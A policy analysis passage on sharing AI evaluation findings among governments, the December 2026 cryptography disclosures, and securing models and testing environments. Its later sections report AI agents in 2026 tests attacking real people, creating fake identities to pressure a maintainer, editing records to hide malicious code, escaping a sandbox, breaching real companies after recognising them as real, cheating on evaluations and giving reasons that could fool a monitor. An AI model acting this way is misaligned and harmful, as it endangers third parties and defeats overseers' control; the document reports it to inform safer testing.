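The memorandum also covers only the two institutes. In 2024 it still covered most of what the US government knew about unreleased models. Since June 2026, however, the NSA, which the memorandum does not cover, has had the main role in assessing cyber abilities.

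### Classified benchmarks and the halt to CAISI's reports

Executive Order 14409 does not list allies among the recipients of its classified assessments. It does list "researchers", and an official could argue that this includes UK AISI's staff. Even then, the agencies would decide whether to share, because the order provides for sharing only "as appropriate", and a foreign researcher would still need permission to see classified material.

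Even an ally that received a score from the classified benchmark would have trouble interpreting it without having seen the tasks. By contrast, when US AISI reported that o1 had solved 45% of Cybench, anyone could look up the 40 challenges and judge how hard they were. The NSA has good reasons to keep its tasks secret, but it could show them to a few cleared British specialists, who could then explain the scores to their government.

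Allies used to be able to get information from CAISI's public reports without any agreement. On 9 June 2026 the Wall Street Journal published *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, by Amrith Ramkumar. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the article cited unnamed sources in reporting that Trump administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government carried out the executive order. A month earlier, the Commerce Department had removed the description of CAISI's agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI from its website without explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

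On 30 June Senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let CAISI publish as much of its research as possible. His office argues that such research helps American companies that build models and benchmarks (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). In his *CAISI Letter* (2026), Budd also praises the centre for publicly comparing Chinese models with American ones. Allies would benefit if he succeeded, though neither argument concerns them.

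The pause continued after the stated reason for it ended in August, when the administration finished its framework under the order. In November the Associated Press still described the centre as having stopped publishing. It is unclear whether the restriction was still in force in December.

The NSA may also have findings more serious than anything CAISI used to publish. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". He does not identify the models or his sources. If he is right, allies may see that a release has been delayed without learning that an American test caused the delay.

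### Confidentiality under the AI Act

The EU's rules also protect companies' information but allow some sharing abroad. Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else who helps apply the Act to keep what they learn confidential, including trade secrets and source code. They may request only the data they strictly need, and they must protect it against intruders. Other articles extend these duties to the documents that developers of general-purpose models hand over.

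The Commission and the member states may still exchange information with each other and issue warnings. They may also give confidential information to regulators outside the EU under an agreement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. Neither UK AISI nor CAISI is a regulator, so this provision probably would not cover them even if the EU signed such an agreement with the UK or the US. The AI Office would probably find it easier to ask the developer for consent, or to give the institutes a warning that contained no company secrets.

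An American agency might hesitate to send findings to the Commission because the Commission works with authorities in 27 countries, and each additional reader makes a leak more likely.

### Four kinds of finding

How widely governments should share a finding depends on who can act on it and what an attacker could do with it. The table lists four kinds of finding.

| Finding | Who needs it | How soon | What they need |
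|---|---|---|---|
| Capability score | Other testers, cyber defenders and ministers | Before release | The score, the model version and the test conditions |
| Weakness in the model's safeguards | The developer, then teams testing similar models | The developer within hours, others once it has a fix | The working attack for the developer, the type of attack for others |
| Newly found software flaw | The maintainer of the software, then its users | The maintainer at once, users when a fix exists or attackers are already using the flaw | Technical details for the maintainer, the fix for everyone |
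| Method for causing harm | The developer's safeguards staff and a few government specialists | Before release | The subject and its severity, and the method only if they must block or check it |

Capability scores are the easiest findings to share. UK AISI published its results for GPT-6.2 Astra two weeks after the launch, including the cost and length of the attacks, without revealing how to break into a network. Before a launch, the same figures are more commercially sensitive because competitors could learn from them how good an unannounced product is.

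A weakness in safeguards is much less dangerous once the developer has fixed it. After OpenAI fixed the flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent, for example, the company had little reason to keep them from an ally. But an attack on one company's safeguards may also work on another's. A government testing the second company's model would want to know about the attack, but a detailed description might reveal the first company's design. In 2024, UK AISI could give the Americans a private attack without this risk because it had developed the attack itself.

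The country that finds a software flaw may not be home to the company that can repair it. If an American test exposed a hole in a German firm's industrial software, that firm would need the details at once, and the German government would need to know which factories to protect until the repair was ready. The American order does not mention foreign software makers, but it does not stop the Treasury's clearinghouse from contacting them.

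Hardly anyone who receives test findings needs a working method for causing harm. If government A finds that a model can supply a missing step in making a toxin, government B's specialists need to know which subject to test and how serious the result was. They can then ask the model their own questions without seeing the answers it gave A.

### The December 2026 cryptography findings

A weakness in encryption is harder to deal with because replacing the encryption can take years. Encryption relies on mathematical problems that take an impractically long time to solve without the key. If someone finds a faster way to solve one of them, everyone whose encryption relies on that problem eventually has to switch to another method.

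Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses do not affect the US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which uses different mathematics designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies had told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and will not publish their methods. The statement mentions no other government.

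According to VandeHei, the companies had been discussing the matter privately with the administration since the summer and had told both the NSA and CAISI. Google reported similar but more limited progress. None of them had broken the encryption, but they believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

The administration asked AI companies to pause cryptography research. According to the New York Times report described in Faisal (2026), *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, the NSA wanted OpenAI and Anthropic to stop, then confine further research to a small team that coordinated with the agency. VandeHei could not establish whether every company complied, and the joint statement does not include an announcement of a pause.

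The public first heard of the discoveries on 2 December, when the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director's office issued a statement that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. The statement named no company (Robinson, 2026, *NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office say AI firms disclosed*). The NSA separately urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography.

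### Which allies knew

Britain is the only ally known to have received a briefing. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told journalists on 3 December that his agency had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. He called the discovery new and valid but declined to identify the algorithms. He said questions about who had made it and why the details were secret were "for NSA" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). His answers are consistent with originator control, since he confirmed that Britain knew of the discovery but left the details to the Americans.

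Whitehouse gave no date for the briefing, so Britain may have known for months or only for days. It is also unclear whether the NCSC checked the mathematics itself or relied on the NSA. The prime minister's office agreed with the American assessment, according to The News International's *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (2026).

Germany's cyber security agency, the BSI, also called for a rapid switch to post-quantum cryptography (*BSI empfiehlt zügigen Umstieg auf quantensichere Kryptografie*, 2026). That is weak evidence of a briefing, because the BSI could have been responding to the NSA's public notice. Canada, Australia and New Zealand, close intelligence partners of the United States, may well have heard privately, but none is known to have confirmed it.

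The NCSC is part of GCHQ, the NSA's British counterpart, which has shared secrets with the NSA for decades. CAISI also knew about the weaknesses, but nothing public suggests that it told UK AISI under the 2024 memorandum. A country can therefore receive an urgent warning through its intelligence agencies even when its AI institute cannot get the model that produced the finding. Allies without such close intelligence ties to Washington, including some with capable AI institutes, have no comparable channel.

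### Whether to tell more governments

American officials had a strong case for telling few people. One of their fears, VandeHei reports, was that China might steal the companies' work and use it to break encryption. Even a short summary could help a rival by revealing which algorithm is weak. Spies also collect encrypted messages now in the hope of reading them later, and new encryption cannot protect messages that they have already copied. The NSA's notice raised the danger of such collection, according to Cornelißen (2026) in *NSA drängt zum Umstieg auf Post-Quanten-Krypto*.

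The same danger is a reason to warn allies soon. Every week that a foreign ministry keeps using a weak method, it sends more messages that an enemy might one day read.

*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports responsible disclosure and closer coordination between AI companies, security agencies and cryptographers, particularly when defenders need time to respond, but it opposes slowing legitimate research. Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who received the 2012 Turing Award, argues that no one can assume discoveries will stay within one country or a few companies, and that slowing research would not stop adversaries from making similar ones. She also argues that encryption earns trust by surviving open attempts to break it. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, which gives her a commercial interest in the subject,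 though her argument does not depend on it.

Goldwasser's argument is about pausing research, not temporarily keeping a dangerous result secret, but it also affects the value of secrecy. Suppose ten allied governments receive a finding, and each has a 1% chance of leaking it within a year. The chance that at least one leaks it is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or just under 10%. If a rival has only a 5% chance of finding the weakness independently that year, telling the ten allies raises the rival's chance of getting it from 5% to about 14%. If the rival already has a 50% chance, sharing raises it to only about 55%.

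These figures are invented and assume that the leaks and the rival's research are unrelated, but they show that the two sides would have to settle how likely a rival is to find the weakness soon. Narrow disclosure makes sense if that is unlikely, and much less sense if the rival will probably find it. The separate discoveries at Anthropic and OpenAI support Goldwasser's view, although the companies have not revealed whether they found the same weakness, and both have far more computing power than most possible rivals.

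### Full results, summaries and warnings

Anthropic handled two earlier sets of results more openly. In July it published attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that neither attack affected any system in use. In November it found a theoretical quantum attack on some of the mathematics behind post-quantum standards. It gave the results to several outside cryptographers two weeks before their assessment appeared.

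Those cryptographers could tell the public what the results meant. CIRG, a group that reviews such incidents, concludes in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the new attack needs vastly more computation than the best known attacks. It advised organisations to continue moving to post-quantum cryptography, choose the highest security level each application can support, and consider combining methods based on different mathematics. Nobody outside the small group that knows the December findings can give such precise advice about them.

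Full results also let an ally check a claim, though it can check some claims without them. Green (2026), in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results*, explains that the HAWK attack is easy to verify because anyone can run the code against a weaker version of the scheme and see whether it recovers the keys. Government B might not need the code, because it could create a key, send government A only the public part, and ask A to recover the secret part. A correct answer would show B that the attack worked without revealing the method.

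The AES attack is harder to check because it only speeds up a task that remains impractical. Green notes that a computer-checked proof can help, but experts still have to check that it proves the right statement. The December weaknesses may be hard to check for the same reason, since the companies had not broken the encryption. An ally would then have to either trust the NSA or have its own mathematicians study the work.

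A summary of test findings is enough for many decisions about AI models. Another government can judge whether to run its own test if the summary gives the version tested, what the model did, how many attempts it had and how much computing it used. The summary can leave out the exploit or the laboratory instructions. UK AISI's published reports are already close to this, so writing a similar summary for allies before release should take little extra work.

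Governments reveal least by sharing only a warning that a model has passed a threshold, but such a warning can mislead. Suppose the NSA's threshold is breaking into 70% of its test networks (an invented figure). Allies would get the same warning about a model that breaks into 71% as about one that breaks into all of them, and no warning about one that breaks into 69%. An ally whose hospitals run old software might want to act at 40%, and would wrongly take the lack of a warning as good news.

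Warnings work best when everyone should respond in the same way, whatever the details. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, jointly warned businesses that AI-powered attacks on advanced systems might be months away. The agencies mostly urged leaders to check that their defences worked and named no AI company, according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. The December warning was more useful because it included a specific remedy, post-quantum cryptography, that organisations could adopt without knowing which algorithm was weak.

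Its vagueness still caused harm. Rumours spread that Anthropic had broken RSA, one of the most widely used encryption methods, and cryptocurrency markets fell into turmoil, Faisal reports. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings that ended when the government and the companies issued coordinated statements to calm people. Britain's NCSC used the American notice to press organisations to meet its existing deadlines.

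Those deadlines differ widely from the American response. The NSA wants sensitive networks to speed up their switch immediately. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that the two companies will move their own systems by mid-2027. The NCSC has kept its target of the end of 2030 for the highest-priority British systems. The difference may be justified, since a hospital network is harder to change than an AI company's servers. But a bank in Madrid or Seoul that knows only about the warning cannot tell which of these dates fits the danger.

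## Protecting models and test systems in several countries

American officials told few people about the December cryptography findings because they feared leaks, and unreleased models raise the same fear. A criminal or spy could do a lot of damage with a model that is strong at hacking and has its safeguards turned off. How much could leak or be stolen from a foreign tester depends on what the developer sends abroad.

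### What crosses a border

When a British team queries a model on servers in California, only prompts and answers cross the border. If the model is working as an agent, its answers include commands that run on the team's computers, so it can attack a network from a machine in London.

A model's weights leave the country only if the developer installs a copy in a foreign facility or hands over the files. Even if the developer's own staff run the copy, a thief who broke into the facility might reach the weights.

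Testers can do a lot without the weights, since a developer can use its own servers to offer them fine-tuning and a version without safeguards. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) rates the risks of different kinds of access. It was written for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, after workshops and consultations with 39 experts. The table gives some of its ratings.

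| Access | Theft of the model | Tampering with the model | Accidental exposure | Stolen credentials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Querying the model | Medium | – | Low | Medium |
| Reading its internals, including weights | High | – | High | Medium |
| Changing its internals | Medium | High | Medium | Medium |
| Seeing test data and results | – | Low | High | Medium |

Hurel and colleagues rate changing a model's internals as the riskiest kind of access overall, because an attacker could plant a hidden flaw that affects everyone who uses the model later. They rate querying among the least risky, and call all these ratings indicative. Their project was supported by Google and covered private testers, not governments.

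UK AISI probably tests models mainly by querying them on developers' servers rather than by holding their weights. Its *Incident Report*, an account of the July 2026 incident described below, says the institute ran AI agents in virtual machines on its own research systems, with the developers' misuse filters off. The report does not mention holding weights. The institute also prices its tests by the token, as a customer of a developer's servers would, though this does not prove where the models ran.

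The American and European arrangements are less clear. CAISI's agreements allow testing in classified facilities, but NIST has not said whether developers bring weights into them. The Commission did not describe the form of ENISA's access to Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra, and it has not announced using its power to demand weights. It is not publicly known whether any government outside the United States has held an American developer's unreleased weights.

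### How the threats grow with the number of testers

Theft of the weights would do the most lasting damage, because nobody can recall a copied file. In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full weights soon appeared on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network.

Suppose n sites each hold a copy of a model, and each has a probability p of losing it in a year. If the sites' risks are independent, the chance that at least one loses its copy is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With five sites and an illustrative risk of 2% each, the chance is 9.6%, compared with 2% for a single site.

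The weakest site matters more than this average suggests. If four sites each have a risk of 0.5% and the fifth has a risk of 8%, the total risk is 9.8%. Removing the weak site reduces the total to 2%, while removing one of the strong sites leaves it above 9%. A developer that wants to protect its weights should therefore check each site's security before it considers the number of countries.

Five governments that only query the model hold no copies, so they add almost nothing to this risk. Their queries could still, in theory, help someone imitate the model. In 2025 OpenAI said that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have trained its own models on the answers OpenAI's models gave to large numbers of automated queries. But a government test needs far fewer queries, and the developer can limit the number.

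Stolen credentials are a greater danger when testers work remotely. Someone who steals a tester's login for a version with safeguards turned off can use the model without obtaining the weights. In April 2026 a small group gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to selected partners. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed the model's location from details of Anthropic's practices that hackers had taken from another company, Mercor. The group had reportedly used the model continuously since its release, though not for cyber attacks.

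Anthropic later cut off the group's access and reported no other problems of this kind, according to Cal-CSIC's *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin from California's state cyber security centre. The group had come in through a supplier's systems, not a government's. The case shows that even a few approved organisations can include many people and suppliers. But Anthropic could end the access, which Meta could not do with LLaMA.

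Insiders are a related threat, and the risk depends more on how many people have access than on how many countries do. If each person has a 0.1% chance of misusing their access in a year, the chance that at least one of 100 people does so is about 9.5%, whether they all work for one American agency or in teams of 20 across five allies. Developers face this threat too. In 2025, US prosecutors charged a former Google employee with stealing secrets about the computers the company uses to train AI.

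Leaked test questions harm the tester more than the developer. Adding another tester does not expose anyone's questions if each government keeps its own private, but a cyber range shared by five governments could leak from any of them.

The model can also learn about its testers. UK AISI reported in April 2026 that it had put OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite the institute's precautions, the agent identified the institute and one of its operators, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. When the underlying model runs on a developer's servers, the agent would normally send such discoveries there in its next prompt.

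The remaining threat is that the model itself acts outside the test. That risk grows with the number of tests, but it depends more on how the tester sets them up.

### The July 2026 incident at UK AISI

On 28 July 2026, UK AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The institute was comparing two cyber ranges by running one kind of hacking challenge on both, with 122 runs across seven models. It had given the AI agents internet access so they could download tools.

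In ten of the runs, agents targeted real people and organisations. The institute counted 19 such actions between 25 and 28 July, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly challenged the code, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. One agent also left public messages for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts.

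The maintainer rejected the code. A member of the public suspected it was malicious and opened it only in an isolated environment. UK AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being alert. It ended all the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour of discovering the problem.

The institute partly blamed its own set-up. It had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran, and had not told the agents to stay away from real people. In some runs, a badly configured prompt led the agent to treat the challenge as unsolvable without going beyond the intended task. But agents sometimes behaved this way even when they had the instructions they needed. On 21 July the institute had already reported that models cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations, which was a warning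 sign.

UK AISI has since been adding detailed network controls to its cyber ranges, along with monitoring that can block an action as it happens. Staff must now justify internet access for each test, and they also check that tasks can be solved by the intended route. The institute worked with GitHub, where much of the activity took place, to remove what the agents had left behind. On 1 October it published an update on its security changes and the work that remained.

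On 23 October it published *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, a study of why the model had behaved this way. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the attack on the maintainer in a simulation with no internet access. They took the agent's summary of its earlier work and added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. With 16 such additions, Mythos 5 still attacked every time, although when asked directly it usually answered correctly that this would harm a real person. When the summary also contained a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

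Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where they had said that doing so would cause harm. The exception was Claude Opus 5.5, and Järviniemi and colleagues suspect this was partly because it recognised that it was being tested. They left GPT-6 Astra out of the comparison because it recognised the simulation too often. In other simulations, published in September, UK AISI found that Astra attempted such attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models.

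A tester therefore cannot rely on instructions or the model's judgement to keep it inside a test. Monitoring the model's written reasoning may not be enough either, because Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for treating real people as simulated. For example, it took a file of instructions for AI coding tools as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, though many human programmers use such tools. A monitor that accepted this reasoning would have let the attack continue, whereas network controls apply whether or not the model treats a person as simulated.

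The transcripts of the attack contained sensitive information, so UK AISI and Anthropic also agreed that a few researchers at each organisation could see the complete versions and a larger group could see redacted ones. UK AISI is sharing the transcripts with METR for an independent review.

### The incidents in OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests

OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face a week before UK AISI discovered its own incident. OpenAI's models had escaped from an isolated test environment by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw. OpenAI published a 37-page account in late August. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) describes significant gaps in OpenAI's monitoring and reports that the company missed warning signs.

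OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations in six runs. The models were working in or through test environments run by the security company Irregular. Anthropic told them in the prompt that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

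Claude Opus 4.7 was told to attack a fictional company that happened to share its name with a real website. It got into the real company's systems and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the company was real but did not stop. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour, then used credentials it had stolen from a security company to go further. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

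These incidents caused more harm than UK AISI's and took longer to find. The earliest dated from April, and Anthropic identified them only on 24 July, while UK AISI noticed its problem three days after the first action. In August a private cyber security tester reported similar behaviour by models, according to CyberScoop.

In UK AISI's evaluation, 8% of runs included an unsanctioned action, while in Anthropic's review, about one run in 23,500 led to a break-in. The two figures count different things, and UK AISI chose an especially hard task and allowed internet access. Still, such a large difference suggests that a test's design matters far more than whether two governments or five run it.

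The July incident came five weeks before Anthropic left UK AISI out of the release of Mythos 5.1, but none of the published reasons for the loss of access mention it, including those Stan reports. OpenAI let the institute test GPT-6 Astra after the incident, even though an OpenAI model had been involved, and Anthropic worked closely with the institute on the investigation. A connection is still possible, but the timing alone is not evidence of one.

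### Ways to protect the model and the test

The developer keeps the most control if foreign testers come to its premises, because the weights stay there and the company can see who uses the model. But testers may be unwilling to bring secret questions into a company's building, and only a few can work there at once. The June restriction would also have barred foreign testers who travelled to California, since it applied to foreign nationals wherever they were.

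An isolated government facility protects the test questions better. If its only connection is to the developer's servers, it can also stop an agent from reaching outsiders. A facility with no outside connection needs its own copy of the weights, which brings back the risk of theft. OpenAI's models escaped from an environment that was supposed to be isolated, so a tester still needs monitoring that can cut the connection.

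Hardware can reduce the conflict between protecting the model and protecting the test questions. Some chips have a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that keeps data encrypted in memory so that even the machine's owner cannot easily read it. Someone elsewhere can also verify which program the chip is running. A developer could use this to protect weights in a foreign facility, or a government could use it to protect its questions on a developer's server. Attackers can still sometimes infer secrets from signals such as the chip's power use or timing.

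For remote testing, Hurel and colleagues recommend more ordinary measures. Testers should log in with physical security keys and get only the access they need, and their credentials should expire automatically when the test ends. Testing organisations should vet their staff and pass a security assessment before they get access. Contracts should require them to report any breach and destroy the data after the test.

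Logging is harder to agree on. A developer that records every query can spot a stolen account quickly, but UK AISI and the Commission both want their prompts kept out of company logs. The developer could instead record only who connected, when, and how many tokens they used, while the tester keeps the prompts and answers in case there is an investigation. The developer would still be able to detect suspicious activity, such as an unusual number of queries at three in the morning.

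Hurel and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that there was no shared international standard for giving outsiders access to frontier models. They leave almost all technical protections to developers and focus on risks from people rather than from misbehaving models. The July incidents exposed a gap in that approach, because UK AISI controlled the network its agents used to reach the internet. A standard written now would also have to cover the tester's systems and procedures, including internet access, live monitoring and the ability to stop a run immediately.

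The US government may already have such a standard in its testing framework, but allies cannot check, and they can hardly meet American security requirements without knowing what they are. The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit group, sued for key documents about the framework. The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the administration later declined to release the documents. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the refusal came in a letter from the National Cyber Director's office.

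The EU's position is just as vague. During the talks over early access in May, a Politico journalist asked whether the Commission was preparing safeguards, since access to a model could itself become a security risk. The spokesman replied only that the Commission would take the necessary precautions where needed, The Decoder reports. Neither the Commission nor the companies appear to have said publicly whether the EU had to set up specific security arrangements before getting access.

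### Whether security justifies exclusive access

The security case for exclusive access is strongest when a test requires moving the model's weights. If CAISI needs to run a model inside a classified facility, the developer has good reason not to place more copies in London, Tokyo and Brussels. But British, Japanese and EU authorities could still query the model on the developer's servers while CAISI tests its copy.

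Remote access removes most of the risk to the weights, but someone could still misuse the model. A criminal with a stolen login for a safeguards-off version of GPT-6.2 Astra would have a tool that can break into a fairly well-defended network for $168. The developer could block the account, but the criminal might need only a few hours. A government that hasn't secured its logins should not get that version, even remotely.

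The risk an ally adds also depends on how many organisations already have the model. Suppose each organisation with access has a 2% chance per year of losing its credentials. If only one government has the model, adding an ally raises the chance of at least one loss a year from 2% to about 4%. If 40 organisations already have it, adding one more raises that chance from 55.4% to 56.3%. Security is therefore a much stronger reason to delay an ally's access if the first partners don't yet have the model than if they do.

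Exclusivity also avoids only the risk that arises while it lasts. If an ally has a 2% chance of losing its credentials in a year, the chance that it loses them in a particular 30-day period is about one in 600. These figures are invented, and the risk could be higher if attackers tried hardest during that month. An official who thought a leak would be catastrophic could reasonably find one in 600 too high, but would also have to consider the chance that the ally finds a danger the American testers miss. That chance could easily be larger.

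The accidents of July 2026 do not support a rule based on nationality. OpenAI's and Anthropic's own testing programmes had accidents at least as serious as UK AISI's, and an exclusive period for American agencies would have prevented none of them. Requiring every tester, American or foreign, to block its agents from the open internet by default could have prevented UK AISI's. To prevent Anthropic's, Anthropic and Irregular would also have had to check that the block was working.
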